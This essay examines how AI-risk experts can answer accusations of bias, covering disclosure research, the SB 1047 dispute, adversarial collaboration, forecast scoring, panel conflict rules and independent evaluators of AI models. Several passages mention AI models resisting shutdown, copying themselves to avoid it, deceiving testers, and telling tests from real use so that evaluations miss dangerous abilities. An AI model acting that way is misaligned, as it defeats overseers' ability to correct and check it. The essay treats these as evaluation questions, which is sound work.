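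An expert who declares her values only to win trust will probably be disappointed. But losing trust is not always bad. If listeners took a campaigner for a neutral expert, they trusted her too much, and a declaration that lowers their trust may bring it closer to what she deserves.

Participants also trusted Spence much more when he called BPA harmful than when he called it harmless, by 1.33 points in the first experiment. If people react to AI in the same way, sceptics will find it harder to earn trust than people who warn of danger, whatever either group declares. This is only a guess, because the participants were online workers, younger and more liberal than most Americans, and they read about a single chemical.

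### Conclusions that hurt one's own side

An accused expert may be able to point to her own reluctant testimony, such as a result she published even though it hurt her cause.

Older experiments suggest that audiences give such statements extra weight. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams reported in 1966 that a criminal was more persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement than for weaker enforcement. In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken found that speakers seemed less biased, and persuaded more people, when they took a position the audience did not expect from them. Cain cites research by Mercer in which company managers who disclosed bad news about future earnings became more credible, at least in the short term.

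Elliott and colleagues found more modest results. They grouped readers by the readers' own values and by what Spence had concluded. In the first experiment, declaring values that fitted his conclusion significantly lowered trust in three of four comparisons, while declaring values that conflicted with it did so in only one of four. Arguing against his own side thus mostly spared him a loss of trust but did not raise it. In the second experiment, on policy recommendations, trust fell significantly in one of four comparisons whether his values fitted his conclusion or conflicted with it. Each comparison involved between 67 and 171 people, so the researchers could easily have missed small effects.

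For a safety researcher, a good example of a concession would be a report that a dangerous ability she had predicted did not appear in a new model. For a sceptic, it might be a public admission that a model had deceived its testers. A concession made before the accusation is more convincing than one made in response to it. It also matters how much the concession weakens the expert's position, since an expert can give up a minor point to make a major claim sound more reasonable.

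### Admitting what the interest could distort

An accused expert can help listeners more by saying where bias could enter her work than by saying that nobody is free of bias, which is true but too general to be useful. For example, she can say that her employer's campaign could affect which incidents she hears about, how harshly she judges reassuring studies, or whether she would feel able to publish a low estimate, but could not change the number of test runs in a public dataset.

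Such an admission may strengthen her position. In *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2025) found that people placed more trust in scientists who accept that they could be wrong. In one experiment, 317 people read about a fictional researcher studying treatments for long COVID. One version quoted a colleague who said that she was "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something", another quoted a colleague who said that she was not afraid to assert what she knows, and a third included no such comment. In another experiment, 369 people read about a psychologist who studied conversations between political opponents. The table shows average trust on a seven-point scale.

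| | Humble | No comment | Not humble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long COVID researcher | 6.43 | 6.17 | 5.62 |
| Psychologist | 6.46 | 5.98 | 5.33 |

All the differences were reliable except the one between the humble COVID researcher and the version with no comment. In both experiments, seeming arrogant hurt the scientist more than seeming humble helped. People were also more inclined to believe the humble scientist's findings than the arrogant one's. An expert accused of bias may therefore take a greater risk by insisting that she is completely objective than by admitting a possible bias.

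But here a colleague vouched for the scientist's humility, and nobody had accused her of anything. Listeners may be more suspicious of an expert who becomes humble only after a critic discovers who funds her.

### Separating judgement from what others can check

An expert who has published her reasoning can tell listeners which parts of it depend on her own judgment. For example, if the researcher who multiplied three probabilities to get 10 per cent were accused of bias, she could say that her 40 per cent figure for AI pursuing unintended goals was the hardest to support. She could explain that she based it on a published set of tests, and that extending those results to future systems was guesswork.

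This limits the accusation to the parts of the estimate that a motive could have affected. A critic can also see which figure to dispute. If he replaces the 40 per cent with 10 per cent, her total falls from 10 per cent to 2.5 per cent, and they can argue about the tests instead of her salary. The case for this benefit rests more on logic than on experimental evidence. The experiments on accusations gave readers no data to inspect, so they do not show whether the public would notice the distinction.

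An accused expert can also point to people who do not share her stake in the debate. A survey is better evidence than a list of famous supporters, because she did not choose the respondents. A researcher who puts the risk at 20 per cent could cite the AI Impacts survey, if she also mentions that its median was lower and that a quarter of respondents gave 1 per cent or less. The survey shows that people outside her organisation share her concern, though many do not. She might add that some respondents have read the same papers as she has or worry about the same grants, so they are not fully independent.

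### Answering before the accusation

Bolsen and Druckman (2015), in *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*, studied when a defence against politicisation works best. They use "politicisation" to mean stressing the uncertainty in all science to cast doubt on a scientific consensus. They asked representative samples of Americans about fracking (a method of extracting oil and gas) and carbon nanotubes (a material with uses in energy technology).

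Some participants read only about scientific evidence, and others read messages that politicised it. Some of the second group were warned beforehand that scientists agreed and that they should dismiss claims to the contrary. Others received the same advice afterwards, as a correction. Pate and colleagues count 12 versions. Politicised messages reduced support for the technologies, and warnings offset this effect better than corrections did. Corrections still helped somewhat when people weren't trying hard to be accurate, although Bolsen and Druckman had predicted that they would fail in that case. According to SRA (2018), slides from a Society for Risk Analysis webinar, corrections could be especially effective when people were trying to be accurate.

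First impressions may explain why timing matters. Bolsen and Druckman describe an earlier study in which people read something favourable or unfavourable about genetically modified food or nanotubes. About ten days later, the participants rated new evidence as stronger when it agreed with what they had read first.

An expert who wants to use this result could mention her funding in the same paragraph as her estimate, before anybody accuses her. She could not honestly copy the warning, because experts have no consensus on the chance of an AI catastrophe. A critic who stresses the estimates' uncertainty is describing the field correctly. The experiment offers only indirect evidence for disclosing early, because it measured support for a technology and nobody in it attacked a scientist's motives.

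### Naming evidence that would change the estimate

If an expert's estimate responds to evidence, she should be able to say what would lower it and what would raise it. She needs to name a result that people could observe within a few years and say how much it would change her estimate. "I would change my mind if AI turned out to be safe" does not help, because she could always say that it hasn't yet.

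An accused expert who says how each possible result of a test would change her estimate has to give consistent answers. Suppose she gives catastrophe a 10 per cent chance, and a laboratory is about to test whether its new model resists being shut down. She thinks the model will resist with probability 0.8 if AI is on course for catastrophe and 0.4 if it is not. The overall chance that it resists is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 44 per cent. If it resists, her estimate should rise to 0.08/0.44, about 18 per cent. If it does not, her estimate should fall to 0.02/0.56, about 4 per cent.

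An expert who would raise her risk estimate from 10 to 18 per cent after a bad test result, but leave it at 10 after a good one, is treating the test as evidence only when the result suits her. The same goes for a sceptic who welcomes every good result and blames every bad one on a flaw in the test. Critics can look for this pattern without knowing the true risk. If the expert writes down in advance what her estimate would be after each result, critics can also check whether she keeps to those numbers. Joint forecasts and outside review can make it harder for her to abandon them.

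### Removing the interest

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. In *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, Moore argues that the conflicts themselves are the real problem and that people should look more at eliminating them. An expert can sell shares, decline a consultancy or stay out of a decision that would affect her income.

Jacob Coxon removed a financial interest by resigning from Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told the outlet that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Resigning could not undo any influence that his years among worried colleagues had on him, and selling shares likewise cannot undo their past effect on a person's beliefs.

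Some interests are hard to remove. A researcher can't easily give up her salary, and the founder of an AI company may have most of his wealth in it. Both can still promise not to advise on the question that affects them most, or let someone else decide which results to publish.

### The dispute over SB 1047

In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in The Batch, the computer scientist Andrew Ng listed reasons people might exaggerate the dangers of AI. One was that new rules create business for firms that help AI companies comply. As an example, he cited a "concerning conflict of interest" involving a prominent backer of SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill. Ng did not name the backer, but his description fits Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS.

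On 19 July, Pirate Wires (2024) had argued in detail that Hendrycks could profit from a market he had helped to create. CAIS's lobbying arm had co-sponsored the bill, which would have required outside audits of large AI models. Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, which launched publicly that week with tools for AI safety. He had testified for the bill on 2 July, when Gray Swan was operating but had not yet launched publicly.

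In his first replies, which Brandon Gorrell quotes in the article, Hendrycks denied that the interests overlapped. He wrote that the bill called for audits like those of an accountancy firm, checking whether companies had done what they said, and that Gray Swan had no intention or plan to offer them. He also called himself an adviser. Gorrell objected that Gray Swan's website listed Hendrycks as co-founder and chief strategy adviser, and that auditors might need data from tools like Gray Swan's even if the company did no audits itself.

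These replies addressed part of the accusation with facts, and readers could compare the bill's audit rules with Gray Swan's products. But they didn't include the size of his stake or any admission that it might affect his view of which rules were necessary. Accepting a promise about a company's plans also requires trusting the people who run it.

Hendrycks could have pointed to supporters who had no stake in Gray Swan. Astral Codex Ten names two other co-sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action. Their support made it less likely that Gray Swan's profits were the main reason for the bill. It was weaker evidence that the bill was a good idea, since co-sponsors support a bill by definition. A full answer would also have mentioned well-informed opponents, such as the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, and said what evidence would have persuaded him to drop the audit requirement.

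On 25 July, six days after the article, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial interest in the company "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and continue as an unpaid adviser without equity. *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Hendrycks said the same in a post on X. When he became an adviser to Scale AI, a data company, that November, he said, "As with other advisory roles, I don't have any equity." He joked that the post paid twelve times as much as his role at Elon Musk's company xAI, $12 a year instead of $1.

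Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September. Ng's letter appeared after Hendrycks had agreed to give up the stake, but did not mention this. It was fair to discuss the stake he had held while the bill was before the legislature, but readers also needed to know that he had given it up.

The divestment counts against the claim that he supported the bill mainly to enrich Gray Swan, because someone with that motive would have had little reason to give up his share before the vote. He remained an advocate, because he still ran CAIS, which according to Pirate Wires had received about $10 million from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. Divesting also did not make his estimates easier to check. TIME reports that he predicted an international AI arms race would have an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and that figure is a judgement whether or not he owns shares.

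Ng acknowledges that a particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says he prefers to argue about the effects of policies. He also says he strongly favours open-source AI, so readers learn his values but not whether he has any financial interest.

### Three invented replies

The people and replies below are invented. In each case the better reply is longer, but it contains facts a listener can use.

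An employee who owns shares in her AI laboratory estimates a 15 per cent chance that people will lose control of AI by 2045. A critic says she is advertising her company's product.

Her poor reply is: "That's an ad hominem. I'm a scientist, and I follow the evidence wherever it leads."

A better reply would be, "I own shares worth about $2 million. They could make me overrate how powerful our models are, or underrate the danger of building them. My 15 per cent estimate is a judgement, but I've published all 400 test runs behind it, including the 377 in which the model behaved well. Most researchers surveyed in 2024 gave a lower figure for a similar outcome. If outsiders repeat the tests on our next model and find no deception, I'll lower my estimate to about 8 per cent. I'm selling the shares in March and will confirm when I have."

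She doesn't claim to know which way her shares influence her, and a listener who distrusts her can start with the 23 bad test runs.

A researcher paid by a campaign for an AI pause publishes a list of AI accidents and puts the risk of catastrophe at 30 per cent. A critic says donors pay the researcher to frighten people.

He could answer badly by saying: "And who pays you? You've been taking money from technology companies for years."

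He would do better to say: "The campaign pays my whole salary, and I'd find it awkward to publish a low estimate. People also send me more stories about accidents than about systems that worked. The list includes every accident that met the rules on its first page, so you can check whether I left any out. My estimate of 30 per cent goes well beyond what the list shows, and many researchers with no link to us think it is far too high. If the rate of serious accidents per user halves over the next two years, I'll lower my estimate to 20 per cent. I can't give up my salary, so I've asked a sceptic to decide which disputed cases go on the list."

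The critic may still think 30 per cent is absurd, but he can now say whether he objects to the list or to how the expert got from it to the estimate.

The founder of an AI company puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.5%. A critic says he is protecting his profits.

An accused expert who runs an AI company would answer poorly by saying, "Of course I run an AI company. Everybody knows that, so believe me when I tell you the risk is zero."

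He has disclosed his interest and exaggerated his estimate, much as the advisers in the coin experiment did. He could have said, "I own a fifth of a company that would have to delay its main product under this bill. That gives me a reason to overrate the cost of the rules and to find fault with alarming studies. I published the same estimate, 0.5 per cent, in 2019, four years before I founded the company. It depends on my belief that AI will improve gradually, which I can't prove. Some academics without a company agree with me, and others put the risk above 25 per cent. If a model copied itself to an outside computer against instructions and two independent teams confirmed it, I'd raise my estimate to 3 per cent. I'm keeping my stake in the company, so I'd rather you asked somebody else what the bill would cost."

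An expert in a short interview won't have time for all this, but she can state the interest, say which part of the estimate is only her judgement, and tell the audience where to find the rest.

### When to concede

An accused expert should lower her confidence when she learns something new from the accusation about how she reached her estimate. A critic might show that she held unwelcome studies to a stricter standard, or that she removed a reassuring result after a donor saw her drafts. She should make a correction in response to such evidence, even if the critic is rude or has an interest of his own.

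She can also ask people who don't share her stake in the answer to estimate the risk from the same evidence. Suppose she gives 30 per cent and they typically give 12 per cent. If she has no reason to think her judgement is better than theirs, she could weight the two figures equally, for example by multiplying their odds and taking the square root. The odds are 0.43 and 0.14, so the combined odds are about 0.24, a probability of 19 per cent. She might keep a higher figure if she knows something they don't, but she would then need to publish it or accept that listeners can't check it.

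If the accusation cites only an interest that an accused expert has already disclosed and adjusted her estimate for, she has no reason to adjust it again. Even if the critic proves that she is biased, she doesn't have to adopt the critic's estimate.

An expert who lowers her estimate in public can give the old figure, the new one and the reason together, which makes it harder for opponents to call the change a confession. For example, she could say, "I said 30 per cent, and I now say 19, because I had given too much weight to tests by my own employer." This is difficult to misrepresent, and it shows that she is willing to lower her estimates.

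### When a short factual answer is enough

Some accusers are not interested in the answer. They may repeat a false claim after seeing the correction, accuse every expert who disagrees with them, or demand that a researcher prove she has no secret donor, which nobody could do. A six-step reply gives them more material to distort and more reason to continue.

The expert should be slow to reach this conclusion, because people readily see bias and hostility in their opponents. Journalists routinely ask experts who funds them, and an angry critic may be right about her funding. If she would answer the same question from a friendly colleague, she should answer it, though she can be brief.

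When the accusation contains a false factual claim, the expert can correct it once for onlookers. If someone posts that a chip maker pays her, she might write, "No chip maker has ever paid me, and my website lists my funders and the amounts." She doesn't need to speculate about why the accuser wrote it.

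## Procedures that make an estimate checkable whatever its author's motives

An expert accused of bias can promise to change her estimate if the evidence goes against her, but listeners have to trust that promise. Some procedures require less trust because they don't depend on knowing her motives. Opponents can design tests together, forecasters can submit predictions for scoring, panels can adopt rules on conflicts of interest, and companies can let outsiders test their AI models.

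### Opponents working together

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree in advance on questions and tests that could settle their dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one on AI that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. Eleven of the 22 participants were "sceptics", who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century below 1 per cent in an earlier tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters and two were specialists. The other 11, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The organisers expected this group to give figures above 10 per cent.

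Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with a member of the other group, where the two had to summarise each other's views. Everyone estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

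The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of the six did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously, not because of the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain why the groups stayed so far apart, since they could summarise each other's arguments well. They also disagreed about a less extreme disaster, the death of more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, to which the median concerned participant gave 32 per cent and the median sceptic 1 per cent.

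The groups agreed on some points where people often assume they differ. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. They disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everybody, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450. When asked about a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the groups gave similar figures, 40 and 30 per cent.

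Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of the disagreement to more general beliefs. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. Out of roughly 250 ideas, one of the best was whether Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, and several more years without one would reassure the concerned group. On average, though, the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about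 21.5. Many other questions mattered to just one group. The concerned participants wanted to know about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power.

The collaboration produced a written record of what would change each person's mind, which critics can later compare with what that person does. It did not show whether motives had influenced the estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues list motivated reasoning among the possible reasons why so much discussion changed so little. They also found that one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Participants may have expected their peers to have good reasons for changing their minds, or they may have been reluctant to disagree with them.

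The procedure also can't correct for who takes part. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants and some of the background reading for the sceptics. The reading did not alarm the sceptics, if that was its purpose. But the researchers chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how common either view is. And the procedure wouldn't reveal an error that both groups shared.

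Most of the same researchers returned to the subject in a 2025 article in *Risk Analysis*. *CruxBench* (2026) lists its subtitle as "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration". Koçak and colleagues think their analysis of podcast interviews gives a bystander much the same map of the debate as the 2023 project did, without months of meetings.

Opponents in other fields seldom convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had tried the method whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer, for example that the work had shown when each theory applied. An AI collaboration that ends in disagreement is therefore poor evidence that either side argued in bad faith.

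### Forecasts that somebody else can score

A forecaster can publicly register short-term predictions with deadlines and have someone else judge the outcomes and score the predictions. Writing the forecasts down matters because experts can misremember them. Tetlock found that many experts remembered giving higher probabilities to events that happened than they actually had.

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

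Suppose Anna, who worries about AI, and Ben, who does not, forecast the same four events. The events and figures are invented.

| Event by the end of 2027 | Anna | Ben | Did it happen? | Anna's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system passes a named test of laboratory skills | 80% | 40% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Outside testers find a model that copies itself to avoid shutdown | 60% | 10% | No | 0.36 | 0.01 |
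| A government halts the training of a model | 30% | 10% | No | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| A cyberattack by AI agents costs over $1 billion | 40% | 10% | Yes | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Average | | | | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Anna did better, but only because of the cyberattack. If it had not happened, she would have averaged 0.16 and Ben 0.10. Four questions are far too few to show who is the better forecaster.

The Brier score discourages exaggeration because forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by stating what they believe. If Anna thinks an event has a 10 per cent chance and says so, her expected score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.09. If she says 30 per cent to help her cause, it is 0.1 × 0.49 + 0.9 × 0.09, or 0.13. But the expected penalty is the square of the difference between the stated and believed probabilities, so it is tiny when both are small. A forecaster who believes 0.5 per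 cent and says 5 per cent makes the risk sound ten times as large and adds only 0.002 to her expected score. A campaigner might accept that penalty for a better headline, and a company founder who understated a 5 per cent risk as 0.5 per cent would face the same one.

Scores also depend on who chooses the questions. If Anna registered only forecasts about new abilities and Ben registered only forecasts about rare disasters, both might build good records. A fairer test would have each choose half the questions and both answer all of them.

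### What the record on AI progress shows

The institute's forecasters have a mixed record on AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the institute's 2022 tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months. Neither group persuaded the other, although the organisers rewarded them for sharing their best arguments. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century at 3 per cent, about eight times the superforecasters' figure.

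Some of their shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts in 2030. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that leading systems reached gold-medal standard on Olympiad questions in the year after January 2025. Both groups' predicted dates were too late, the superforecasters' by about ten years and the experts' by about five.

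The entry *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* on the reference site You On AI reports that a follow-up in September 2025 found the same pattern, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent chance to benchmark results that AI systems went on to achieve. A 9.7 per cent forecast for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.82. But forecasts will look too low if we check only events that happened, so a fair assessment would also include results that AI systems failed to achieve.

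The institute has since asked a range of experts to choose among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, but nobody can fully score their answers yet.

The experts' higher estimate of extinction risk deserves slightly more trust, because their forecasts of the speed of progress were more accurate and some sceptics' low estimates depend on slow progress. But a forecast of AI's abilities is only a weak guide to the danger. In the 2023 project, the two groups agreed almost exactly about what AI would be able to do by 2100, yet their final estimates of the risk of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150.

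Forecasters also have little experience predicting that far ahead. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, questions in one large comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters stayed open for an average of 214 days. They cite a study in which experts' 25-year forecasts were more accurate than simple extrapolation from past rates on at least some questions, but much less accurate than their forecasts for two years or less.

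Small probabilities are also hard to check against a track record. Suppose Ben gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 0.1 per cent chance, and none happens. The probability of this result is about 90 per cent if his figures are right and 37 per cent if each disaster was really ten times as likely. The likelihood ratio is only about 2.5, so even Ben's perfect record hardly helps a listener judge whether he can tell a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk.

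### Conflict rules for panels

Governments often rely on panels of experts instead of individual forecasters, so it matters who sits on them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has had a conflict of interest policy since 2011. Under the current version, IPCC (2024), a person has a conflict of interest if she could gain directly and materially from a report's conclusions, whereas bias is a strongly held point of view. The IPCC has people disclose conflicts and then give up the interest or stay out of the decision. It deals with bias by appointing authors who hold different views.

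Under these rules, a professor who campaigns unpaid for an AI pause would have a bias that the panel would need to balance. If the campaign paid her salary, she would also have a financial interest to declare. Jacob Coxon's former stake in Anthropic would not count, because the policy covers only current interests, not the lasting effects of past ones.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, has less detailed rules. Governments asked for it at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out its principles and procedures.

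| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Authors fill in a form before they start and report changes every year | Reports should be transparent about contributors' interests, but the principles include no form |
| Recusal | Authors with a conflict must resolve it, for instance by recusal or by selling the asset, with rare exceptions | The principles include no rule |
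| Balance | Selectors seek a mix of expertise, views and affiliations | The process should include experts with a breadth of views |

The IPCC's rules are stricter, but outsiders can't check how well they work. The conflict-of-interest forms are confidential, and the IPCC destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends. In March 2013, the committee that reviews conflicts checked the forms of all 45 members of the IPCC's leading bodies and found no conflict, though it asked one person for more detail (IPCC 2018). Some committee members had earlier worried that the forms contained too little information. A reader can't tell whether the leaders had no conflicts or gave too little detail to reveal any.

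The AI report relies more on balance and on showing disagreement. Bengio has the final say over its content, but members of an international advisory panel can have their dissent noted in a footnote or appendix. The UK government (2025) says the first full report followed these principles.

Bengio and colleagues list Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan among the senior advisers to the 2026 edition. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, who belonged to the writing group, both consider extinction estimates too unreliable for policy. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the reviewers, but the writers decided which comments to accept. The list of contributors gives their affiliations but not what shares they own or who funds their research.

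In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticize a newer United Nations panel on AI because its first report names its funders but not the amounts, and contains no declarations of members' interests. They stress that this is not evidence of capture. They want the panel to publish individual declarations in a searchable database, as the European Medicines Agency does, and to add a standing committee with rules on recusal.

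Tucker and colleagues also observe that the report concentrates on frontier AI and catastrophic risk, as some of the panel's best-known members do in their own research. Declaring shareholdings would not reveal whether those members chose the topics that matter most or the ones they know best. They therefore ask the panel to explain how it ranked its topics.

### When the people with a stake know the most

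A panel that excludes everyone with an interest might lose the people who understand the subject. IAP, a network of science academies, notes in its conflict-of-interest policy that the most competent people in a field often hold posts that look like conflicts. It adds that a panel may need someone with a strong view to balance someone else's, and concludes that rigid rules won't work.

Excluding experts with a stake in the answer is especially difficult for AI, since few people outside a company have watched it train its most capable models. An exclusion rule that looks neutral could also lower the panel's estimate without making it more accurate. If the organisers removed company employees and everyone whose donors fear AI, the remaining experts would probably know less about AI safety research. In Field's survey, the experts who knew least about that research were also the least worried.

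The IPCC lets an author with an unresolved conflict of interest stay if the author can make a "unique contribution" and the IPCC can manage the conflict. It must then publish the conflict and its reasons for keeping the author. A panel on AI could also have company researchers present test results and answer questions, while people without shares in the company write the estimate. The company would still influence the result if it chose which tests to present, so the panel would need the right to ask for others.

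Survey organisers can include everyone, ask respondents about their employer, shares and funding, and publish the median estimate with and without each group. If the median were 10 per cent for everybody and 9 per cent without company staff, the staff could not have distorted it much. If staff gave 25 per cent and everyone else 5, readers would know that the groups differ but not whether the cause was money or inside knowledge. Separate figures also can't correct for people who decline to answer.

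### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators try to use tests instead of relying on what a company says about its models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that they usually give an AI system questions or scenarios and study its responses. Some look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, some look for bad behaviour, such as lying, and others assess the company's safety procedures.

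In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems acted in ways their developers had not intended, Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic. Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea for OpenAI, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). On 29 September, leaders of six large technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

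Anthropic says embedded evaluators would have roughly the access of an employee, so they could watch training and talk to staff, whereas an ordinary evaluator might test a finished model shortly before its release. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess. Accenture would not meet that condition, because it and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money.

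Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, explain how an evaluator's ties to a company can affect an assessment. An evaluator may depend on repeated contracts with the company, own shares in it from an earlier job, or hope to work there later. They compare this with Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that overlooked signs of fraud while auditing the energy company Enron, which was also paying it millions in consulting fees. They also cite research on financial auditing in which such incentives systematically made findings more favourable to management. These incentives would lead an evaluator of AI to understate danger, so they do not support the accusation that evaluators invent risks.

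Control over access can matter as much as money. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, and it disputed Balesni's claim that staff were now afraid to speak to outsiders. CNBC reports that OpenAI was completing contracts with outside assessors at the time. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an evaluator who relies on employees to explain what happened will learn less if they fear for their jobs. A contract could protect such conversations and let the evaluator publish a list of everything it asked to see but was not shown.

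A different objection is that evaluators share the outlook of the people they check. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022, after three years as a researcher, to found the organisation that became METR. She wanted a neutral outside body to develop tests, but also felt she could advocate safety practices more effectively from outside. Sceptics could worry that people who leave a lab because they fear AI will find what they expect, and critics of the companies could worry that former colleagues will go easy on them.

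Her background doesn't show which of these would happen, if either, but it does mean that evaluators' errors may be correlated with those of safety researchers at the labs. Paying evaluators from a common fund would make them less dependent on any one company but wouldn't change their outlook. To get a different outlook, a company would have to admit at least two teams, one led by people who doubt the danger, and let each see the other's raw results.

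Even a fully independent evaluator may get the wrong answer. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to generalize results beyond the settings of the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, regardless of who funded the test.

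Participants in the 2023 collaboration named as one of their best cruxes whether METR would find a model that could copy itself. This would work as a crux only if the sceptics accepted a report that METR had found such a model and the concerned group accepted a report that it had not. Both groups would have more reason to accept the result if they agreed beforehand on what counts as self-copying, how much help the testers may give the model, and which transcripts METR must publish. They would also need to agree on how hard the testers must try before a failure to find the ability counts as reassurance.
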